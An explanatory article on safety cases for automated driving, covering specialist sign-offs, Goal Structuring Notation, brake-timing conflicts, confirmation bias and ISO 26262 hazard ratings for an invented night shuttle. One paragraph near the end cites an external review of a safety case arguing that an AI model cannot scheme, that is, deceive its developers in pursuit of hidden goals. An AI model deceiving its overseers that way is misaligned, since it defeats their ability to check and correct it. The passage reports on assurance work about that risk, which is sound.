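# Safety cases for automated driving systems and the specialist sign-offs behind a release

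## What is a safety case for a self-driving vehicle, and who signs it?

A safety case for a self-driving vehicle is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it before the vehicle carries passengers on public roads and revises it when the software, the hardware or the area of operation changes. Specialists in functional safety, the safety of intended behaviour, cybersecurity, privacy and vehicle approval each review and sign for their part of the work. The company's management then decides whether to release the vehicle, and in many countries a public authority must also give permission. The assurance package consists of the safety case and the specialists' reports, certificates, lists of open items and signatures.

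### The vehicle and its limits

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software in a self-driving vehicle that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, without a person watching the road. The driving task covers steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the surroundings, but not choosing the destination.

The engineering standards body SAE International sets out the usual scale of automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS). At Level 3 the system drives, but a person in the vehicle must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, for instance by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, so nobody aboard needs to be able to drive. The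 equivalent international text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), gives examples of a Level 3 feature for heavy traffic on freeways and a Level 4 feature for a marked-off city centre. A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, and one car may have features at several levels.

Each such feature has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions its developer designed it for, such as roads, speeds, weather and light. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a single neighbourhood in good weather.

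In an invented example, a driverless shuttle follows a fixed city route at up to 40 km/h. It is a Level 4 vehicle, and its ODD and approval cover daylight only. The developer wants to add night service in the next release and has chosen new cameras for it. The streets, stops and top speed stay the same, but the daylight tests included no headlight glare and no pedestrians in dark clothing between street lamps. The new cameras also bring new components, software and recordings of people.

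### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim in a safety case is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the shuttle gives way to pedestrians on crossings at night". Evidence is the test results, analyses and operating records that bear on the claim. The argument is the reasoning that connects them, such as why several hundred runs on a closed track with dummies in dark coats justify a belief about real people on the real route. Under the definition in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, the case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote this definition in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), written for Waymo, the American robotaxi company. A complete set of the documents that the standards require is not enough to meet it. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), such a set was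 enough for driver assistance but is not enough for automated driving.

The top claim of a safety case is usually the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable when society's moral standards make it unacceptable in its context. UN and EU rules call a risk unreasonable if it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) notes that neither set of rules defines "risk" or "safety". It also explains that nobody can sensibly promise zero risk, because developers cannot foresee every situation on an open road and a vehicle cautious enough to avoid all of them would hardly move. The people who sign the safety case therefore accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety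 measures are in place.

The safety case came to road vehicles from industries with a longer history of disasters. Britain began to license nuclear installations after the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to that industry in 1965. The chemical accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976 led to British rules in 1984 that required operators of hazardous plants to produce safety cases. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was a safety case for every offshore installation, according to Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018). Rules for railways followed in 1994, and British defence procurement adopted safety cases in the same decade. Carmakers began to use them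 seriously with ISO 26262, the functional safety standard. UL 4600 and the guidance document ISO/TS 5083 later addressed automated driving.

Safety cases have spread widely, but how much they have improved safety is less clear. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six British industries and found that they had adopted safety cases because written reasoning seemed plainly better than unwritten reasoning. Hardly anyone had measured the effect on accidents. Aircraft certification does not use safety cases and has an excellent record. The official review of the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, severely criticised how engineers had built and assessed its safety case.

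### Why a driving test or a mileage total is not enough

An examiner licenses a human learner after a short road test, assuming that someone who can manage a few manoeuvres can manage much else. Long experience of people supports that assumption, but it doesn't support the same assumption about software that has learned to drive from data. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar exam for automated vehicles, but treats it as only half of an assessment because it covers only situations that the testers already know. Unknown failures can also occur in ordinary conditions; the paper cites a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The other half of the assessment tests the system in simulated traffic where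 dangerous encounters are more frequent than in reality, then adjusts the resulting crash rate to account for the difference.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) finds no rigorous answer to when testers may stop or how much risk remains when they do. If added scenarios expose only "5,000-year bugs", fixing them may help less than fixing a smaller number of "5-year bugs" that ordinary driving would have revealed.

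Ordinary driving, though, takes very long to prove anything about deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how long. Let R be the probability of completing one mile without a fatality and C the desired level of confidence. The vehicles must then cover

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a single death. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so R is 0.9999999891, and for 95% confidence n comes to 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. One shuttle averaging 20 km/h for eight hours every night would need roughly 7,600 years.

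Waymo had covered 271 million driverless miles by September 2026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports the company's claim that its vehicles had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. This is substantial evidence about injuries, but Waymo could gather it only after release and across many software versions. It also provides little information about particular mistakes. On 30 November 2026, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported the recall of all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles because robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

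A small fleet provides even less evidence about serious crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo could show a statistically significant reduction in injury crashes after 5.4 million miles, but a typical human driver would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. If such crashes occur independently, a fleet no safer than that driver would have a 30% chance of having none, so the absence of such crashes would be very weak evidence that the fleet is safer.

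According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), no method covers everything with enough confidence, so Waymo reviews each candidate release against twelve criteria, including system safety, cybersecurity, collision avoidance and compliance with traffic rules.

### Five kinds of expertise

Suppose the shuttle hits a pedestrian on its first night. A camera may have frozen on an old image, the software may have mistaken a dark coat for a shadow even though the camera worked, or an intruder may have altered the software through a maintenance connection. Nolte and colleagues describe faults, insufficient functions and attacks as separate sources of hazardous behaviour, which leads to harm when someone is in the way and nothing brings the situation under control.

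Preventing the same accident takes different work in each case. An engineer who studies component failures can estimate how often a camera freezes and check what the shuttle does next. Her estimates don't help with the dark coat, where nothing failed, or with the intruder, who chooses the moment and will try again. Two other problems can arise without a collision. An employee might use the shuttle's recordings to follow a passer-by's movements, or the company might run a night service under an approval that covers only daylight.

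The five specialities divide the work as follows.

- Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as the frozen camera. The standard behind it is ISO 26262.
- Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but whose specification or performance falls short, as with the dark coat. Its standard is ISO 21448.
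- Cybersecurity specialists look for ways in which an attacker could mislead the vehicle, alter it or take control of it, and check the defences. They work to ISO/SAE 21434.
- Privacy specialists examine what the vehicle records about passengers and passers-by, why the company needs it, who can see it and for how long. In the European Union the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation.
- Homologation means showing that a vehicle meets the legal requirements of a market, often by obtaining type approval from an authority. For Level 4 vehicles in the EU the requirements are in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, and UN Regulation No. 185, a draft that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments in July, may extend common rules to more countries.

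### Gates and signatures

Each speciality has at least one gate, a review point that work may not pass until stated conditions are met. For the shuttle's new cameras, a functional safety gate might require the team to run every planned fault test and resolve every failure. Closure evidence is the set of records the reviewer needs to declare those conditions met. In this example, it consists of the test plan, the results, the analysis of each failure and proof of each repair. A slide reading "testing complete" would not be enough, because the reviewer could not check it.

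The reviewer's sign-off is a named person's recorded judgement that the gate's conditions are met for one identified version of the system. That version, called the baseline, is the frozen set of hardware, software, maps, operating conditions and documents to which the sign-offs apply. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues describe a similar practice at Waymo, where approval covers a specified hardware and software configuration on a particular vehicle for a particular use, such as ride-hailing. If the shuttle's developer changes the camera software after the functional safety reviewer has signed, her sign-off still applies only to the old baseline, and someone has to work out whether her reasons hold for the new one.

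A reviewer can also give conditional acceptance, a sign-off that is valid only if listed conditions are met. For example, the SOTIF reviewer might accept night service in dry weather but exclude rain until the team has finished its tests with wet lenses. If the developer cannot keep the shuttle in the depot when it rains, the condition is not met and the acceptance is not valid. A hold is a decision to block a release or document until it passes a stated gate.

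### Acceptance, release and approval

A specialist's sign-off covers only what that specialist reviewed, though people outside the field often take it, or a certificate, for permission to drive. The cybersecurity reviewer who signs for the night release, for example, has judged the defences of one baseline, not whether the cameras can pick out a pedestrian.

Release is the company's decision to put that baseline into service. Whoever makes that decision must weigh all the sign-offs together, along with their conditions and the residual risk, and may refuse even when every specialist has accepted. Waymo (2025) reports that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for readiness. In Waymo's own process, the release decision is separate from the safety case. Reviewers assess each candidate under the company's safety framework, while the safety case documents that framework and tests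 whether it is sound.

An authority's approval is a legal permission, and its form varies by jurisdiction. In Europe, a vehicle needs type approval before it goes on the market, whereas in the United States manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal standards. US states may add their own conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an amended ODD for Waymo's driverless service on 21 November 2025, and Waymo then filed papers with a second regulator, the state's Public Utilities Commission.

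The older industries faced the same choice about the authority's role. Cullen (1996), in *The Development of Safety Legislation*, explains that under the 1984 rules for chemical plants the regulator could demand improvements to a safety case but did not formally approve it. Under the stricter 1992 offshore rules, an operator could not lawfully start until the regulator had accepted the case, and could be prosecuted for departing from the procedures in it. Cullen also records a long-standing objection that strict licensing tends to shift responsibility away from the operator. The objection applies to vehicles too, and it is a good reason for the company to make its own release decision even where an authority will check the result. The shuttle's developer needs both its own decision and the authority's approval. If the approval covers only daylight, the developer may not start the night service,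 even if all five specialists have signed and its management is ready.

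## How do specialists' findings become one argument?

The claim that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk at night is too broad for any single test, so the author divides it into smaller claims until a test, an analysis or a record can settle each one. Engineers can test, for instance, whether the shuttle stops for a dummy in a dark coat or detects that a camera has frozen. At every division, the author has to explain why the smaller claims together are enough to support the larger one. Specialists supply most of the evidence for the smallest claims, but the divisions higher up fall outside every specialist's field, and mistakes there are easy to miss.

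### Goal Structuring Notation

Many developers draw the argument as a diagram. The most popular notation for this, according to *SmartGSN* (2024), is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly proposed in his 1998 doctoral thesis at the University of York. Its elements are few:

- A goal is a claim.
- A strategy explains how the author divides a goal into smaller goals. *Combining software evidence* (2005) gives the example "argument by elimination of all hazards".
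- A solution points to a piece of evidence, such as the analysis of one hazard.
- Context fixes the conditions and the meaning of terms, for instance by naming the list of hazards that "all hazards" refers to.
- An assumption is a statement that the author relies on without proving it here, and a justification gives the reason for a choice.

A line with a solid arrowhead shows that one element supports another, and a line with a hollow arrowhead connects an element to its context. A diamond under a goal means nobody has developed that goal yet.

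*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, by Marvin Loba and colleagues, contains a small worked example for an automated truck. The goal is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD, which excludes heavy snowfall. The general pattern they started from had two supporting goals: the truck measures conditions such as snowfall correctly, and it recognises from them that it has left the ODD. Both could be true of a truck that kept driving through the snow. Loba and colleagues therefore added a third goal, that recognition triggers a manoeuvre to bring the truck to a safe state, and gave it its own evidence. They also concluded that a pattern with such a gap needs repair before reuse.

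The diagram would have looked just as tidy without the third goal. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) points out that GSN removes some of the ambiguity of prose, but that using it is no evidence that the argument is good. One remedy is to write a confidence argument alongside the main one. The main argument, often called the risk argument, traces how the design removes or reduces each hazard, and the confidence argument explains why a reader should trust a particular step. For the shuttle, the confidence argument would include the reasons for trusting track tests with dummies.

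### The shuttle's argument, from top to bottom

The shuttle's top claim could read: "This baseline poses no unreasonable risk when it carries passengers on the city route at night, in dry weather, at up to 40 km/h." The context is the ODD, the route and the company's criteria for unreasonable risk. One assumption is that the street lamps are on. The strategy is to argue separately about faults, insufficient functions and attacks, and then about how they combine. The table follows one claim from each speciality down to a piece of evidence; all the details are invented.

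| Speciality | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | If a camera freezes, the shuttle notices within 100 ms and comes to a safe stop. | Log of test runs in which engineers froze the image on purpose |
| SOTIF | The shuttle detects a pedestrian in dark clothing between street lamps from at least 25 m away. | Results of track tests with dummies |
| Cybersecurity | An intruder cannot alter braking commands through the maintenance connection. | Report by hired testers who tried to break in, with proof of the repairs |
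| Privacy | Staff can open recordings of passers-by only for a permitted purpose. | Audit of the access log |
| Homologation | The approval covers this baseline, on this route, at night. | The authority's certificate and the list of versions attached to it |

The first three claims are part of the safety case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety case as the argument together with the documents it refers to, so the three pieces of evidence are part of it too. The rest of the cybersecurity report, on matters such as theft of payment details, is outside the safety case but in the same assurance package.

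The privacy claim also belongs beside the safety case, because combining their evidence would strengthen neither claim. The two still need a cross-reference, because a privacy measure can invalidate safety evidence. If the privacy team had the cameras blur faces before the software detected pedestrians, the track tests with unblurred images would no longer apply.

The safety case can include the argument that the shuttle meets the law's safety requirements, but not the homologation certificate, because the certificate doesn't show that the cameras work. The case also excludes the signatures and the management's release decision, since they are judgements about the case.

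Practice varies. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases in several industries for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). Eleven had worked on cases that covered several properties, such as safety, security and reliability. One described a bad experience of combining safety with security.

### The structures on offer

Developers can base the upper levels of the argument on published structures, though these serve different purposes. UL 4600 is mainly useful for finding gaps. It sets criteria for an acceptable safety case and lists the minimum topics to cover, including safety culture, maintenance, towing and refuelling, but it does not prescribe how to build or format the argument. It works well as a checklist, which is how some of the practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed used it.

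ISO/TS 5083:2025 applies specifically to automated driving at Levels 3 and 4. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an overarching specification that extends ISO 26262 to vehicles with no driver to fall back on and incorporates the principles of SOTIF. The standard covers design through to monitoring, incidents, changes and updates after release. According to Favarò and colleagues, an earlier draft also called for explicit criteria of acceptable risk for each known source of harm. For the shuttle, "safe enough at night" would then need separate criteria for, say, hitting a pedestrian and braking so hard that a passenger falls.

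Waymo's 2023 approach starts by dividing hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from how the platform is built, such as a blind spot caused by the placement of a sensor. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, such as driving too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards cover the rest of the service, including badly secured cargo and intruders. These layers do not match the specialities one to one. An electronic fault can produce bad driving, and a weakness in perception may call for a different sensor. The SOTIF reviewer therefore cannot take only the behavioural layer and leave the other two to colleagues.

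Waymo then checks whether the case is credible. Working from the top down, reviewers ask whether each acceptance criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together support the top claim. Working from the bottom up, they ask how rigorous each piece of evidence is and how much of the problem it covers. Waymo also checks whether it follows the processes the case describes.

In Waymo's collision avoidance tests, the software has to do at least as well as a computer model of an attentive human driver across set groups of scenarios. The tests only cover conflicts that somebody else starts, so even a perfect result would provide no evidence about how often the vehicle itself surprises other people, and other methods have to measure that. Waymo writes its argument in tables of plain language instead of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), mainly so that its own staff can use and maintain them.

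Loba and colleagues asked what an argument structure must contain for an outsider, such as an approval authority, to judge it. They derived ten requirements from the literature and their own experience, and arranged the argument accordingly. A context argument introduces the vehicle, its operation and the company's vocabulary. The product argument shows that the vehicle meets its risk criteria, both statistically over all driving and in particular scenarios. The process argument covers whether the organisation can build and maintain such a vehicle. It includes a conformity argument about standards, which a company follows voluntarily, and a compliance argument about the law. A soundness argument covers what the argument's writers did about doubts in the argument itself.

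Separating standards from law is useful for the shuttle, because the homologation specialist can find her part without reading the rest. Loba and colleagues applied the structure to an automated truck project, which shows that it is workable, but they did not test whether it helps reviewers find more mistakes.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, concentrates on challenging the argument. A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might be false, and the team must either answer it or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares the search for defeaters to the search for hazards, since both should be systematic and leave a record. It also describes a countercase, a whole argument that the top claim is false. For the shuttle, one defeater might be that the track was dry and evenly lit, but on the route a wet road surface reflects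 headlights into the cameras. Restricting the service to dry weather answers only part of this, because a road stays wet after the rain stops.

The method also requires authors to state what each step depends on. In the example by Chen and colleagues, the claim "the vehicle is acceptably safe" becomes "the vehicle meets all its requirements", which is easier to test. This step works only if the requirements are complete and correct, so that condition becomes a side claim that needs its own support. Chen and colleagues also divide the work into 15 stages, from requirements to field updates, and each stage into six factors, such as people, tools and methods. The resulting 90 headings guard against forgetting a topic, but a small shuttle developer could spend most of its effort filling them in.

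A developer can combine these structures. For the shuttle, it would be sensible to use the arrangement by Loba and colleagues, check its contents against UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083, and list defeaters for every important claim. If time is short, the defeaters deserve priority, because the other structures mainly help people organise what they already know.

### When authentication delays the brakes

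Even a complete set of well-supported claims can fail in combination. Suppose the shuttle's main brake loses pressure. The functional safety team has calculated that the backup brake must reach its required force within 200 ms, during which a shuttle at 40 km/h travels 2.2 m. The response includes three messages in sequence: the brake unit reports the fault to the brake controller, the controller relays it to the driving computer, and the driving computer commands the backup brake.

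The cybersecurity team wants to authenticate these messages. The sender attaches a code computed with a secret key, and the receiver checks the code before acting, so an intruder without the key cannot forge a braking command. Computing and checking the code takes 8 ms per message, which is within the team's own limit of 10 ms. The figures below are invented worst cases.

| Step | Without authentication | With authentication |
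|---|---:|---:|
| Brake unit detects the loss of pressure | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Three messages pass in sequence | 15 ms | 39 ms |
| Computers process the fault and choose a response | 25 ms | 25 ms |
| Backup brake builds up force | 90 ms | 90 ms |
| Total | 180 ms | 204 ms |

The functional safety engineer measured a delay of 180 ms on a version of the shuttle without authentication and signed off. The cybersecurity engineer found that authentication adds 8 ms and also signed off. Both measurements are correct, but the total delay is 188 ms, which is 4 ms over the shuttle's limit.

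Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, use the term fallacious composition for inferring that a system has a property because its parts have it, without considering how the parts interact. They found this fallacy in an argument about European air traffic. The argument assumed the whole airspace was safe if each region was safe, and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

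A shared requirement would have exposed the conflict in the shuttle: "After the main brake loses pressure, the backup brake reaches its required force within 200 ms in the worst case, with message authentication switched on." Both specialists' claims should link to this requirement, and one named engineer should be responsible for the whole 200 ms and how it is divided. Of the 20 ms to spare, she might allow 15 ms for authentication, which is 5 ms per message. The cybersecurity team would then see at its first bench measurement that 8 ms per message is too long.

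The joint review should happen when the team settles the vehicle's network design, before either speciality starts its main tests. The two specialists and the brake and network engineers go through the chain message by message. A dedicated chip that cuts the delay to 2 ms per message would bring the total down to 186 ms. Having the brake unit report directly to the driving computer would remove one message and bring the total to 191 ms, if the processing took no longer. Leaving one message unprotected would also meet the limit, at 196 ms, but the cybersecurity reviewer would have to show that an intruder couldn't exploit it.

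Four milliseconds correspond to less than 5 cm of road, so someone at the review will probably suggest ignoring them. That might be right if the 200 ms limit includes a generous margin, but the functional safety team should then redo the calculation and record a new limit. If the signed limit stays at 200 ms while the system takes 204 ms, everyone who later relies on that limit will be using a false number.

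The same meeting has to settle what the backup brake does with a command that fails the authentication check. If the brake ignores the command, a forgery has no effect, but the shuttle also won't brake when a fault has damaged the code on a genuine command. If the unit instead stops the shuttle after two rejected commands in a row, an intruder could halt it in traffic by sending invalid ones. Neither reviewer can choose between these risks alone. Once the group has chosen, the engineers repeat the fault test with authentication switched on, and both reviewers cite the same result.

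### Shared assumptions and a single baseline

Traceability means that a reader can follow recorded links in both directions between a claim, the requirement behind it, the part of the design that meets the requirement, the test, and the version tested. The links show which claims are affected when something changes. Diemert and colleagues mention one industrial case with around 500 elements, too many for anyone to remember how they connect. Loba and colleagues also want the links to reach back to the standards, so that a reader can see which clause led to which decision about the development process.

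Assumptions need the same treatment because several specialists often rely on one of them. The shuttle's top speed is an example. Suppose that it needs half a second to react to a pedestrian and then brakes at 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 40 km/h this comes to 21 m, so detection from 25 m is enough. At 50 km/h it comes to 31 m and the same cameras are no longer good enough, although nothing about them has changed. The 200 ms limit for the brakes and the approval papers may depend on the top speed too. If five reports each contain their own copy of "40 km/h", someone who changes one copy may never find the other four. The assumption should therefore exist once, with an owner, and every claim that needs it should point to it.

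All the evidence must also refer to one baseline. Suppose the functional safety tests used software version 4.1, the pedestrian tests used version 4.2 with a longer camera exposure, and the attempted break-in used version 4.3 with authentication. Each report could be accurate even though no shuttle had ever had all three tested properties at once.

Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful. Evidence from before a change can still count, but somebody has to claim that the change does not affect the result, give reasons and let a reviewer challenge them. For the brakes, the claim would have been that authentication does not affect the response to a loss of pressure, and adding up the delays would have quickly refuted it.

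### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

The most serious objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. People who set out to prove that a vehicle is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, uses "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. Under this definition, the author has to reach a conclusion that the company already wants. Favarò and colleagues cite her later criticism that GSN's tree of separate claims can also encourage the bias.

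The standard example of a safety case that failed is the loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Leaking fuel caught fire on an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Safety cases exist to prevent this kind of technical failure. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* notes that the official report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and condemned a "culture of paper safety". *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* connects the accident with engineers' habit of collecting evidence first and then writing an argument around whatever they have. It adds that many carmakers still leave the argument until the end.

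Leveson prefers a prescribed process. In a 2014 discussion on an engineers' mailing list, she argued that someone who must follow specified steps does not choose which information to show the regulator, so the bias cannot affect what the regulator sees. She also doubted that American regulators could find enough people to evaluate free-form arguments. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, asked in reply why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs would not suffer from the bias just as badly. He has a point, because someone must still interpret the result of a prescribed test. Automated driving also has no complete prescribed process yet because, according to Loba and colleagues, the field has not agreed on which standards a developer must follow.

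Accident records don't settle whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates than others. Wilkinson called this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Drilling for oil and flying airliners differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety cases. Leveson's request that supporters produce scientific evidence for their method was fair, though. Habli, Hawkins and Alexander, who work on the method themselves, accept in *Safety Cases* (2021) that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible criticism. They reject the idea that teams only ever write safety cases at the end of development, and add that most other safety activities are no better proven.

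Other replies concern how to write a better case. Hawkins argues in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) that the bias thrives when people treat the case as a document to produce after the fact, and that they can do better without new notations or tools. Waymo added two columns to its tables, one for limitations and one for counter-arguments, where authors must name the alternatives and explain why they rejected them. At Waymo, people other than the owners of each method also write the case.

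These measures are plausible, but few published cases show them in use. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of literature and gathered only six safety arguments that recorded defeaters, counting those from its authors' own drone projects. Companies may record such doubts in internal files.

There is better evidence that reviewers find flaws, and that they miss many. In the study by Greenwell and colleagues, two reviewers independently read three real safety arguments and marked faulty reasoning. One argument supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The first reviewer found 15 fallacies and the second 18, but only four were the same, which made 29 different fallacies in all. The four shared findings were all of one type, evidence that had no bearing on the claim. For instance, three of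 the four statements offered as support for the design of pilot training reported only that someone had specified parts of the training. The reviewers had none of the 13 fallacies of other types in common.

Their disagreement was somewhat smaller than the comparison suggests, because the first reviewer stopped marking one repeated error after a few instances. They found ten and eight fallacies in the argument about the whole European airspace, again with four in common. In the third argument, for a nuclear waste store, one reviewer found three and the other none, and they later agreed that one of the three was sound reasoning. Neither reviewer was judging whether the systems themselves were safe. If a single reviewer finds nothing wrong with the shuttle's argument, that is only weak evidence that the argument has no flaws. Two reviewers should work separately and pool their lists, including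 the findings they disagree on.

Looking for defeaters seems to help. Twelve of the 19 practitioners interviewed by Diemert and colleagues had used them. One recalled that their organisation had written a safety case for every release of a product, then tried the method and found about 25 previously unknown problems, around 12 of which had no easy fix. This is one person's recollection, without a comparison group, but the product's earlier safety cases had passed without revealing those problems. The interviewees' main complaint was that nobody knows when to stop looking. Thirteen had a negative opinion of methods that express the remaining doubt as a number, and only two had used one on a real system.

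Outside reviewers can also find basic faults in a case by a well-resourced developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined a case from another field, which argued that an AI model lacks the ability to deceive its developers in pursuit of hidden goals. The reviewers found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms and unanswered defeaters. Two of them each took a different branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. The same arrangement would suit the shuttle's specialists.

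Software can take on part of the reading. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested four language models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, on arguments in GSN. The models identified some real weaknesses, but they also reported some that didn't exist and often gave advice too general to use. Today's models are much stronger, so the result is a poor guide to what they would miss. Before relying on one for the night release, a developer could test it on an old safety case with known flaws.

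## What must be shown before functional safety is signed off?

The functional safety reviewer signs off on one branch of the shuttle's safety argument, the claim that electrical and electronic faults pose no unreasonable risk. Under ISO 26262, the developer must show her that it has found the faults that could hurt someone, decided how strictly to guard against each, built and tested the safeguards, and had other people check the work. If the cameras work as designed and still miss a pedestrian, ISO 26262 does not apply, and the problem goes to the SOTIF reviewer.

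ISO (2018) describes the sequence in Part 2 of the standard:

1. The item definition describes the system, its boundary and the conditions it works in.
2. The hazard analysis and risk assessment rates what could go wrong and sets safety goals, which are the top-level safety requirements.
3. The functional safety concept assigns safeguards to parts of the system.
4. Engineers develop the system, its hardware and its software, and test each against its requirements.
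5. Safety validation checks the result in the vehicle, including the assumptions about how people will behave.
6. The release for production records the decision to go ahead, which takes the independent checks into account.

For an existing vehicle, the work starts with an impact analysis to determine whether the system or its environment has changed. Both have changed for the night release. The brake parts are the same, but the team must reassess the hazards of brake failure because the daylight rating may have been based on the assumption that pedestrians would see a runaway shuttle coming.

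### Severity, exposure and controllability

A brake failure in an empty depot may do no harm, while the same failure at a crossing can kill. Analysts therefore rate each combination of a hazard and a situation, which the standard calls a hazardous event, on three scales. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020), in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, a study for the US government, list the classes:

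| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
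| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure is the probability that the vehicle is in the situation, such as approaching an occupied crossing. It does not depend on how often the brakes fail, so a developer cannot lower the rating by buying more reliable brakes.

The three classes together give the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and determines how strict the later work must be. The standard uses a lookup table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, gives the label QM (quality management) instead of an ASIL, and the company's ordinary quality processes are then enough.

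### Controllability when nobody is driving

In a conventional car, controllability mostly means the driver's ability to avert harm. Class C2, for example, means that between 90% and 99% of drivers could do so. From Level 3 upwards, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262*, the class generally rises to C3, because the person in the vehicle may be unable to control it at all. For a hazardous event with severity S3 and exposure E4, going from C1 to C3 raises the rating from ASIL B to ASIL D.

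The standard also lets analysts lower a hazard's rating if pedestrians, cyclists, passengers or other drivers can act to avoid harm. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, analysed a driverless lorry that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder of German motorways. They rated failure to stop for an obstacle as QM because people can generally get out of the way of a vehicle travelling at 12 km/h or less. They expected very low controllability for Level 4 vehicles with passengers. A lower rating on these grounds would be hard to defend for a shuttle that approaches at 40 km/h in the dark.

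In *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026) took a more doubtful credit, for automatic emergency braking. They rated the braking of driverless delivery vans in a depot as QM where the operator restricts pedestrian access, and as ASIL B at up to 25 mph where it does not. They explain that the rating is no higher than B because the van's emergency braking makes the situation partly controllable. That reasoning holds for a lost radio link, but emergency braking cannot compensate for lost brakes, because it uses them. Becker and colleagues state that a measure that improves controllability must be independent of the system under analysis, which rules out the credit for lost brakes. ISO adds that a team may not take credit for an external measure in the hazard analysis and then count it again as a safeguard in the safety concept.

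### Rating a loss of braking

For the shuttle, the hazardous event is that the main brake loses pressure as the vehicle approaches an occupied crossing at 40 km/h.

Severity is S3 because Pandey and colleagues treat an impact at 25 mph (40 km/h) as life-threatening. Exposure is E4 because the route has crossings that people use all evening. Becker and colleagues found that the standard gives no guidance on vehicles with a fixed route, which may meet a generally rare condition, such as a railway crossing, on every trip, so it is sensible to rate exposure on the actual route. Controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D.

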